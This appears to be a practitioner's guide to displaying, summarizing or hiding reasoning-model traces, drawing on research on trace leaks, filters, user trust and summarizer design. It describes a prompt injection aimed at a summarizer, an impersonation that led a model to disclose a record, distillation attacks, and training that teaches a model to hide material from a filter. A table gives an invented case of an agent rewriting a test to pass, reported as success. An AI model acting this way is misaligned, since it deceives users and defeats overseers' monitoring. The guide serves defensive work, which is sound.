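In the second part of the OpenAI example with the forbidden number 5, the user asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The model's answer again avoids the forbidden word, but its raw reasoning quotes the secret instruction in full. In the first part, where the user was only counting, the reasoning paraphrased the instruction. A request that directly invites the model to break a rule may be more likely to make it quote the rule exactly.

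In another case from Otroshi Shahreza's study, a user logged in as Emma claimed to be Liliane, who had permission to see a third person's record. In its reasoning, Qwen3 8B noted that "the initial rule" named Emma as the logged-in person, then explained away the mismatch and disclosed the record. Anyone who read that trace would learn the rule and how to get around it.

In an example from Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to reveal the user's age, but then started reasoning again in its answer, where the user could see it. It gave the age as 41 and mentioned its instructions about placeholders. Reasoning appeared in about 6% of the model's answers in that study, though not all of it would have revealed an instruction.

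These cases come from a demonstration and two experiments, which do not show how often reasoning reveals instructions in real products. A deployer can measure this for its own system. The furniture shop would first list the facts it does not want customers to read, such as the 25% ceiling on refunds and the instruction never to mention it. It would then write requests likely to draw out each fact, such as a customer asking for the largest refund available or demanding 30%. It should also run ordinary requests, since the model may restate a rule even when the customer isn't pushing for more.

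The search should cover dollar amounts as well as wording. The refund ceiling on a $240 desk is $60, so the reasoning could reveal the ceiling without mentioning a percentage. If the test finds such leaks, the shop could enforce the ceiling in its refund software instead of stating it in the model's instructions, so the model would have no ceiling to reveal.

### Harmful content

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss's analysis channel does not meet the safety standards for answers. The company left this gap on purpose because it believes that directly training the reasoning to look acceptable would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehavior. The model may therefore work through a dangerous request in writing before refusing it. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning may contain made-up information.

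Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1 soon after its release. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, they used GPT-4o to judge the reasoning and the final answers separately, and found that the reasoning was less safe on most of their benchmarks.

A much larger comparison suggests that severe cases are uncommon. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, taken from public collections of harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards and real conversations. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on each of 20 kinds of harm. The reasoning scored worse on average for all 15 models, but the largest average gap was only 0.028 points.

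Li and colleagues treated a score of 4 or more on any kind of harm as severe. The share of prompts that produced severe reasoning followed by an answer below that threshold ranged from 0.02% for gpt-oss-20b to 3.05% for DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small open-weight model. In one such case, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to poison someone's food. The model refused, but its reasoning had already covered doses, ways to mask the taste and how to avoid detection.

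The figure for gpt-oss-20b was the lowest in the study, at about 8 prompts in 41,000. This gives context for OpenAI's warning, which covers what training does not guarantee but gives no estimate of how often harmful reasoning occurs. However, gpt-oss-20b had the second-largest average gap between reasoning and answer, so its milder problems were concentrated in the reasoning.

The opposite failure also occurred, when reasoning that scored below the threshold was followed by a severely harmful answer. In six of the 15 models, this was the more common failure. A deployer that checks only the reasoning would miss these answers.

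Many of the prompts behind these numbers were hostile, so a furniture shop should expect lower rates from its customers. The scores for the Gemini and Claude models may be based on summaries instead of raw reasoning.

Content filters made for prompts and answers, including newer ones, are often less accurate on reasoning. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reported that existing moderation tools had trouble finding risks in reasoning traces. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 filters on 5,000 exchanges in English and Chinese. Fourteen were most accurate on users' prompts, less accurate on answers and least accurate on reasoning. WildGuard, for example, had an F1 score of 86 out of 100 on prompts, 70 on answers and 60 on reasoning. The best filter for reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84, close to its 86 on answers, so choosing a filter carefully can remove most of the difference.

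Even that filter could not reliably locate the harmful words, scoring only 15 out of 100 when Wu and colleagues tested whether it could identify the passage that made a trace unsafe. A deployer should therefore withhold the whole of a flagged trace instead of relying on the filter to remove the unsafe part. *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides sentence-by-sentence labels that show where a trace shifts from considering a request to planning harm, which could help developers build better filters.

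In *TRACE*, 46% of the reasoning traces were unsafe, but this is not an estimate of the rate a deployer will find, because more than half of the prompts were unsafe and two of the four models had been altered to stop them refusing.

### Drawing a sample

Published rates depend on the model, the prompts and the definition of a leak, so a deployer has to measure its own. It could proceed as follows:

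1. Define what counts as a leak before reading any traces, and count each kind separately. The shop's assistant will often repeat a customer's own name, so counting every name would say little. Another customer's details, the refund ceiling and seriously harmful material are more useful categories.
2. Before launch, run invented customers through the complete product, with its real tools and in every language it supports. Use both ordinary and hostile requests, and keep the results apart. Hostile requests are good for discovering what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often it will happen in normal use.
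3. After launch, choose conversations at random from all of the product's traffic, not just from complaints, and take one trace from each. Similar items add less information than their number suggests. In a separate test of stereotypes, Otroshi Shahreza used 896 question pairs built from 17 basic items, and they were worth only about 60 independent pairs.
4. Search the sample automatically for known details, then have a person read every trace in full, because the filters miss too much.
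5. Mix in some traces with planted leaks, to learn how many the search and the readers catch.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the length of its reasoning.

Suppose a large furniture chain handles 50,000 conversations a day, and its staff read 300 randomly chosen traces without finding another customer's data. The true rate of such leaks may still be well above zero. If a share *p* of all conversations contains one, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The chain can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%, or about 500 leaks a day.

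| Traces read, with no leaks found | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Conversations a day, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | About 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 15 |

Dividing 3 by the number of traces gives nearly the same result. If the staff had found one leak in the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 conversations a day.

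The calculation also assumes that the staff notice every leak. GLiNER2 caught 56% of leaks on average in Ahrend and colleagues' comparison. If the chain had relied on a filter with that catch rate, the same clean result would be consistent with a leak rate as high as about 1.8%, or almost 900 conversations a day. The chain can measure its own catch rate with the planted leaks in step 5.

Random samples usually miss very rare problems, so finding them takes a different method. If severely harmful reasoning occurred in 0.02% of conversations, the rate that Li and colleagues found for gpt-oss-20b, the chain would have about 10 cases a day. A random sample of 300 conversations would miss all of them 94% of the time. To find such cases, the chain would have to run a filter over all its traces, have people read the ones the filter flags, and keep testing with hostile requests.

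## Choosing whether to show, summarize or hide reasoning

After sampling its traces, a deployer knows what users would read if it displayed the traces. It can then choose among four display options. The table shows each one for Dana Whitlock's refund.

| Display | What Whitlock sees before the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Everything the model wrote, including her address, "Is she trying it on?" and the 25% ceiling | Exposes private and confidential material |
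| Summary | "Looking up the order and the damage policy, then working out a partial refund." | Takes a second model and may omit the deciding reason |
| Progress updates | "Checking your order" | Give no grounds for the answer |
| Nothing | A waiting symbol | Gives no sign of a wrong turn until the answer arrives |

The choice concerns only the customer's screen, since the shop can hide a trace from Whitlock and still use it for monitoring.

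Trust that rises equally for right and wrong answers does users no good. This weakens a common argument for showing more reasoning, that it earns users' trust. If the model has miscalculated Whitlock's refund, she needs a display that helps her notice the error. Several experiments since late 2025 have measured how much people trust a model that shows its reasoning, and some have also measured whether that trust was justified.

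### Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this most directly. In the study, 125 high-school graduates recruited online each judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned a 25-cent bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

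The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the explanations and arguments from the question and the answer alone. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

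| Display | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

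Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", making people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They also concluded that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures don't support this. People who saw raw traces accepted more right answers than the answer-only group and accepted wrong ones about as often. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as for people who saw both sides of the argument. The summary group also accepted more right answers than the answer-only group, and it accepted fewer wrong ones.

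The answer-only group also had the highest false trust of the five groups. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without help, in effect conceding that the explanations helped. Their description best fits the one-sided explanation, because people who read it accepted the most wrong answers.

The study is too small to rank the displays. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the raw trace's 6.6-point lead in accuracy over the answer alone has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the true effect could be anything from a 3-point loss to a 16-point gain. The 14.6-point difference in accepting right answers only just exceeds its margin of about 13 points, and a table with this many comparisons can easily produce one such result by chance. Both margins assume that a person's eight judgments are independent, so the real ones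 may be wider. The results include no significance tests. A study would need about 110 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the raw trace in only 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they called the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they called it unhelpful. A confusing trace may sometimes be a useful warning that the answer is wrong, which a tidy summary could remove. A deployer that puts a thumbs-up button under its reasoning panel will therefore learn what text convinces people, which may not be the text that helps them catch mistakes.

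### Trust that the advice has not earned

A display of reasoning can raise trust without changing the advice. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about their feelings. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds. The panel stressed expertise for one group and emotional support for another. The same prompt generated the advice for everyone.

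On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot scored 71.6 with the expertise panel and 61.7 with no panel. The panel's text played no part in producing the advice. It came from a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions. One participant still took the text as confirmation that the chatbot's information came from "reliable sources".

Cox and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice was good, and their panels were much shorter and smoother than real traces. Their result is mainly a warning about reassuring status messages. If the shop's assistant displayed "Drawing on our furniture experts" while it looked up an order, customers might trust it more for no good reason.

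People also miss many flaws in reasoning, even when asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and one chain of a model's reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They left some chains sound and put a single type of error into each of the others.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the model (1 to 7) |
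|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Even the 39.4% figure for missing steps probably overstates how often readers detected the errors, since some readers also reported errors in sound reasoning. Readers who missed an error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12, about the same as readers of sound reasoning, while those who noticed one gave it 1.99. Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words like "might" and 40.5% when it used words like "definitely".

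Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. The result still matters for summaries, which leave out steps by design. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning chains from six models with no planted errors. Missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains.

Showing a model's reasoning can even persuade people to set aside something they know and the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire and gave them advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw each candidate's rating for personality fit, which counted for more than education or experience. The researchers told them that the model didn't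 have this rating.

Participants made their own decision first, then saw the model's advice and could change their minds. Their final decisions agreed with the model's advice 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2% with no reasoning, 16.2% with brief reasoning and 15.0% with long reasoning.

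That shrinkage may partly reflect a better starting point, because seeing the reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions in the first half, when the model knew everything they did. The rise in agreement is harder to explain this way. Shortening the text did not help, so a deployer can't assume that a summary is less persuasive than a longer account. Asking people to decide first, or telling them what the model lacked, did not remove the effect either.

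### Experts and evidence they can check

Specialists might do better, since they can compare the reasoning with what they already know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while GPT-4 gave others a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The explanations were tidier than raw reasoning because the researchers had requested them.

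Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its steps and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The explanations still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for the model's correctness. They had no significant advantage when the analysis included only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

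The explanations at least did not make the radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They followed one about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Showing alternatives therefore doesn't automatically make people more critical, even though the arguments for and against did comparatively well in Palod and colleagues' study.

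Sources let an expert check an answer against something outside the model, but they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an assistant's answer and its cited sources. They rated whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

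When the assistant was right and a physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support the assistant's answer, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. Apparent support from a source was harmful when the assistant was wrong. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the assistant, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

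The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, and on 65.8% when they didn't. These percentages are based on small numbers, and the researchers did not choose at random which answers had convincing sources. Some physicians may also have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

People outside medicine also ask for something to inspect. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a small study of a chatbot and a dashboard, participants tied their confidence to whether they could see the underlying values. This is evidence of what users want, but it doesn't show that seeing the values improved their decisions. A price or a measurement is also easier to check than a model's account of its own thinking.

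### The developers' case for raw text

Developers have a stronger claim to the raw text than most users because they can test what they learn from it. In *Massive Regression*, the May 2025 protest against Google's switch to summaries, the opening post received 107 likes. Developers in the thread described several uses for Gemini's raw reasoning:

- They could see where the model had misread a request, then reword it and try again.
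- They could check whether the model was following their standing instructions.
- They could find long stretches of failed work and clear them from the conversation before continuing.
- They could read criticism that the answer left out. One developer said the reasoning pointed out flaws in his or her work, while the answer avoided them.
- They could compare the amount of reasoning with the number of tokens on the bill.

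Most of these uses still work even if the trace isn't fully faithful. A developer who suspects the model misread an instruction can change the instruction and see whether the result improves. Whitlock can't test this because she can't edit the shop's instructions or rerun her case.

Google's fullest reply, later in *Massive Regression*, made a similar distinction between app users and developers. VentureBeat identified its writer as Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He wrote that summaries made the Gemini app a better product because very few people read or would read the reasoning there. He accepted that raw reasoning was clearly valuable to developers and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He could also imagine it becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning. More than a year later,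 Google's programming interface still offers developers only summaries.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on the exam-problem study, doubted that most users could make sense of raw reasoning. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. This is a good reason not to show traces to every user, but developers can search a long trace for the step that went wrong.

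The same dispute arose over coding agents in April 2026. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, wrote that the product now hid thinking by default because "most people don't look at it". Skipping the summaries also reduced delay, and users could turn them back on. One developer replied asking to see the actual thinking instead, because it would need no summary and so add no delay.

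Hidden reasoning can make faults harder to diagnose. Cherny examined one user's sessions in which Claude had made up details such as a software version and part of a code identifier. Claude had written no reasoning on the turns with made-up details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. A user who can't see whether the model reasoned can't spot this pattern. A few turns from one user do not prove that missing reasoning predicts errors, but they give developers reason to want to know when it is missing.

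Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced many of that spring's complaints about Claude Code to three faults in the software around the model. One fault, introduced on 26 March, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, so the agent carried on without a record of why it had chosen its current course. Anthropic said that two unrelated experiments, one of which changed how the product displayed thinking, had at first made the fault hard to reproduce.

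In the forum thread *Agent replies/thinking/reasoning in IDE missing*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, complained that useful notes appeared while the agent worked but vanished when it finished. The notes were also missing from the exported chat. A deployer can avoid this by saving progress updates with the finished task.

### Does distillation matter to a deployer?

Providers also hide raw reasoning so that rivals can't train cheaper models on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

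This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and it doesn't measure how much their models gained. It suggests that hiding reasoning makes copying harder, since those competitors went to some trouble to obtain the reasoning. It also shows that hiding has limits, because Anthropic was already summarizing long reasoning when it released Claude 4 in 2025. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) likewise found that showing only answers or summaries does not prevent distillation.

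These concerns give the furniture shop little reason to hide its model's reasoning. If the shop runs an unmodified open-weight model, a rival can download the same model and generate as much reasoning as it likes. If the shop rents a closed model, the provider has usually withheld the raw reasoning already.

A deployer that has trained its own version of a model, by contrast, may have much the same commercial reason to hide reasoning traces as OpenAI had with o1. If a furniture chain trained a model on 20 years of its repair decisions, for example, the traces might show how its best restorers diagnose a damaged joint, and a competitor could learn from them.

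People could also use a deployer's product to distill the model behind it. Anthropic described resellers that spread their traffic across its own interface and third-party cloud platforms, mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones. A furniture shop's assistant that answers any question could attract the same traffic, and the shop would pay for it. The shop would do better to limit how many requests each customer can make and keep the assistant to questions about furniture, since hiding the reasoning would not solve this problem.

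### Questions to ask, in order

The order matters because an early answer can rule out a display that a later one would favor.

1. Can the deployer obtain the raw text? With most closed models it can't, which leaves summaries, progress updates or nothing.
2. Could the text reveal anything that this reader should not see? If the deployer's own tests find other people's data, confidential instructions or dangerous material, it should not show raw text. Filters miss too much to make it safe, and a summary needs checking too.
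3. What could the reader do with the reasoning? A developer can change a prompt and a physician can compare the reasoning with the patient. If the reader can neither check it nor act on it, it can only persuade.
4. Is there better evidence to show? A price, a policy clause, a test result or a passage from a guideline gives the reader something to check outside the model's own account. The deployer should show this first.
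5. Will the reader need to wait or step in? A task that runs for minutes or changes files calls for progress updates, which should remain available afterwards.
6. Does the display help users catch mistakes? The deployer should try it on people like its users, with some wrong answers mixed in, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept. Satisfaction ratings can't replace this test.

If questions 3 to 5 give no reason to show more than the answer, the deployer should show only that. The table gives one reasonable outcome for each of three products.

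| Product | While the model works | With the answer | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | "Checking your order" | The facts and rule behind the decision | Review by a person |
| Coding agent | Progress updates, saved with the task | Changed code, commands and test results | A summary, or raw text for the staff who maintain the agent |
| Clinical assistant | A short status message | A written explanation, the patient facts used, source passages and missing information | The case against the suggestion |

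For the furniture shop's chatbot, question 2 rules out showing the raw text. A summary would add delay and another chance of a leak, and Kilpatrick's experience suggests that few customers would read it. The facts behind the offer are more useful to Whitlock. If the answer shows that $24 is 10% of the $240 she paid, she can correct the price or dispute the percentage. The shop can keep its 25% ceiling private, but the explanation should not imply that 10% is the most it ever pays. People are bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out, as Park and colleagues' readers showed.

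A general-purpose chatbot has more reason to offer a summary of its reasoning that users can click to open. Someone who asks for help with algebra can check each step, and people who don't want the summary can leave it closed.

For the coding agent, question 3 is a reason to show much more, because the user can read the code, run the tests and stop the agent when it takes a wrong turn. Question 2 still matters, since a trace may contain a password from a settings file or the deployer's own instructions. OpenAI's request to keep gpt-oss's raw reasoning from end users also covers developers who buy a coding agent. A public product should therefore show users summaries and keep the raw text for the staff who maintain it. It could also mark the steps on which the model wrote no reasoning. Users should treat the mark as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a problem, since models often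 skip reasoning on easy steps.

The clinical assistant's readers want to know the basis for its advice. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. In the United States, decision-support software must meet four criteria to fall outside the rules for medical devices. One, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration reissued its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January.

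Raw reasoning is a poor way to provide that basis, because the clinician would have to separate the deciding facts from dead ends and irrelevant details. A short explanation written for the clinician is easier to review, especially if the relevant passage from each source appears beside the claim it supports. The assistant should also list the information it doesn't have, such as the results of a physical examination, although Chen and colleagues' participants deferred to the model even when they knew what information it was missing.

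The evidence on showing alternatives is mixed, so the hospital should test the effect of showing the case against a suggestion before adding it to every answer. The tests should include wrong suggestions with plausible citations, because physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 such cases that Chanda and colleagues recorded.

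## Producing and checking a summary for users

A deployer that uses a provider's closed model gets its summaries from the provider, but one that holds the raw reasoning has to build its own summarizer if it wants to show users a summary. The summary may reveal something the deployer meant to withhold or omit something the user needed to know.

### From raw text to screen

The furniture shop's chatbot can do without a summary, but Dana Whitlock's refund is short enough to follow through every step.

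1. The server collects the raw reasoning. It saves the text in the working copy as the model writes, and cuts a second copy into passages, ideally at the end of a paragraph.
2. A second model summarizes each passage. Its instructions describe the kinds of material to leave out, such as customers' details, suspicions about them and bargaining limits. They should not list the shop's actual secrets, because the summarizer could then repeat them.
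3. A filter checks the draft. It searches for Whitlock's address and for the figures 25% and $60, and a classifier looks for harmful or confidential material that has no fixed wording.
4. The server releases the summary if it passes. If it fails, the customer sees a fixed line such as "Checking your order", never the raw text.

The filter needs both a text search and a classifier that responds to meaning. Suppose the summarizer writes, "This customer has claimed twice before, so I'm checking whether the damage is genuine." The search would pass this draft because it contains no address or secret figure, so only the classifier could stop it.

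The summarizer also reads text that the customer partly wrote. If Whitlock's message includes "repeat all your notes in full" and the model copies that into its reasoning, the summarizer may follow that instruction. The shop should mark the trace as material to summarize and give the summarizer no tools. The shop still needs the filter, since models sometimes follow instructions in text they were only supposed to read.

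Asking the summarizer to list the main points first may make its summary slightly more faithful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries of documents with summaries by five models, and the human summaries won 68% of comparisons on faithfulness to the document. When the models first listed the three to five most important claims and the evidence for each, the human summaries won 65%. The gain could be larger or smaller for raw reasoning, which is messier than most documents, and the extra step takes time.

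### Keeping the summary away from the reasoning model

The reasoning model should continue from its raw text and never receive the summary. Whitlock's summary omits the desk's price and the rule about photos, so a model that continued from it would have to look both up again or guess. An error in the summary would do more damage. If the summarizer turned "open at 10%" into "10% is the limit", the model would treat that as the shop's policy. A deployer can accidentally send the model the summary if its software stores only that version and returns it as the conversation history.

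Providers keep the summary separate from the model's reasoning. When Google switched to summaries in 2025, some developers complained that Gemini's answers had become worse. Kilpatrick replied in *Massive Regression* that the summary was "purely cosmetic", because the interface returned it afterward and the model still reasoned with its full thoughts. Anthropic likewise states that the model doing the thinking does not receive Claude's summaries.

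If a deployer trains its own version of a model and rewards reasoning traces that pass the filter, the model may learn to leave out material that would fail the filter while still behaving the same way. A deployer that uses a separate summarizer can clean up the summary without altering the reasoning, as long as it keeps the filter's results out of the training data.

### What checking costs in delay

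The filter has to finish before any text appears, because deleting text from the screen doesn't make the user forget it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes 100 tokens a second, the summarizer needs 1 second for each passage and the filter needs 0.2 seconds.

| Length of each passage | First summary appears after | What the filter has read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.7 seconds | A sentence or two |
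| 200 tokens | 3.2 seconds | A paragraph |
| 1,000 tokens (the whole trace) | 11.2 seconds | Everything |

Showing the summary in short passages makes it seem faster to users but harder to check. Dangerous instructions may seem harmless when read one sentence at a time, so the filter should reread the earlier passages along with each new one. Even then, if the filter flags the fifth passage, the user has already read the first four. For subjects where a brief exposure could do harm, the deployer should check the whole trace before showing any of the summary, and display a status line in the meantime.

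The answer doesn't have to wait for the summary. In many products, the deployer can generate the summary only when a user clicks to open it. By then the trace is complete, so the filter can read all of it. The user waits a second or two, and the deployer doesn't pay for summaries that nobody opens.

### The providers' own summarizers

OpenAI has described its summarizers mainly in terms of what they remove. It trained the one for o1 to avoid disallowed content (OpenAI, 2024). In *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025), a company representative said that a processing step would simplify complicated explanations, remove unsafe ones and translate the result into the user's language. For ChatGPT's research agent, according to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, a copy of o3-mini with its own prompt wrote the summaries, and the company ran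 its standard content and safety tests on that copy too. Simplifying and translating are useful, but either can change the meaning of the reasoning.

According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O*, its summaries organize raw thoughts under headers, with key details and notes on actions such as using a tool. They arrive in increments when the deployer streams the response. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas "with minimal added latency". For Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed, which helps people who write prompts.

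These documents describe what the summarizers should do. Each company has both the raw reasoning and the summary, so it could measure how often a summary omits the deciding reason, but none of the documents reports that figure. Anthropic also doesn't quantify "minimal."

A deployer should avoid writing summaries in the first person, because a reader could easily take them for the reasoning model's own words. OpenAI's sample summary about the capital of France is written this way ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"). A third-person sentence such as "The assistant compared the price with the damage policy" is less misleading.

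### Progress updates have a different author

The model doing the work writes a progress update for the person watching. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is investigating a login test that fails after an hour. The agent writes that the retry code never refreshes an expired token, and that the agent is about to edit a file to fix this. A reasoning summary of the same step might also include the other causes the model had considered.

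The deployer receives a shortened version of the update, normally a sentence or two. Claude still gets the full note it wrote when the block is sent back.

Updates are too irregular to be the only way a product shows that it is still working. Claude writes at most one before each tool call and may write none. It writes fewer at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, and a pause of several seconds before an update begins is normal. The product therefore needs its own status line to fill the gaps. With OpenAI's models, a deployer can ask for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning so that the user has something to read sooner.

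Progress updates can also reveal reasoning that users should not see. For example, "Checking Dana Whitlock's two earlier claims" is accurate, but the shop would not want her to read it. Deployers should put updates through the same filter as summaries.

### What summaries let through

In 2024, OpenAI tested o1-preview on its standard set of harmful requests and found that in 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. The company attributed this content to the summarizer, but the test compared the summary only with the answer, so the content may instead have come from the raw reasoning. OpenAI also checked summaries for improperly reproduced training data and found none.

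For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the summarizer scored 0.95 on its standard refusal test, meaning an automatic grader found no policy violation in 95% of cases. That score counts every unsafe summary, while the 0.06% figure leaves out cases where the answer was also unsafe, so the difference between them does not show that the summarizer had become worse. Both figures come from prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and neither measures whether summaries reveal details such as a customer's address or a shop's refund limit.

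### What summaries lose

A summary can be harmless, fluent and still useless for catching a mistake. The lines in this table are invented examples involving a coding agent.

| Raw reasoning | Tidy summary | Summary that keeps the point |
|---|---|---|
| I think the limit is 30 requests a minute? Can't find it in the docs. Go with 30. | The limit is 30 requests a minute. | The agent assumed a limit of 30 requests a minute and could not confirm it. |
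| Upgraded the library, login broke, put the old one back. | The agent kept the current library. | The agent tried a newer library, which broke the login page. |
| Still failing. I'll change the test to expect 0 so it passes. | The agent updated the tests, which now pass. | The agent changed a test so that it would pass. The fault is still there. |

The tidy version of the last row is the most harmful, because the user would probably accept the work. Leaving out the dead end in the middle row also matters, because the user might then try the same upgrade next week.

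There is very little evidence on how often summaries in commercial products leave out something the user needed. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the providers' own summaries. Any summary leaves out detail, so this finding does not show how often users needed what was missing.

Outsiders can't do much better, because they can read the summary but not the encrypted reasoning, and the answer is no substitute for that reasoning. They can compare the summary's length with the number of reasoning tokens on the bill, but that doesn't show whether the summary left out anything important. They could test their own summarizer on an open-weight model, but the result would not apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's summarizers. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social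 Science Research Council, noted that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries were to the full reasoning.

One kind of loss, a missing summary, is visible without access to the raw reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gave OpenAI models cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. The summaries came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens, depending on the setting. The researchers considered the remaining summaries "possibly unfaithful" and did not score them.

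Empty summaries have several causes. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described them as known and expected under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. Users in another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, found that one summary setting had stopped returning summaries while the others still worked. Google warns that Gemini may return no summary for a simple request. A summarizer might also refuse. A commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* remembered one that would not summarize some sexual role-play, but could not find the example. The product should never present an empty summary as a sign that the model didn't reason.

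### A test plan for a deployer with both texts

A deployer that holds the raw reasoning can make the comparison outsiders can't.

1. Collect pairs. Take 300 random traces with their summaries, and 100 more chosen because the reasoning contains doubts, failed attempts, shortcuts or material to withhold. Report the two groups separately, since only the random one can show how often faults occur.
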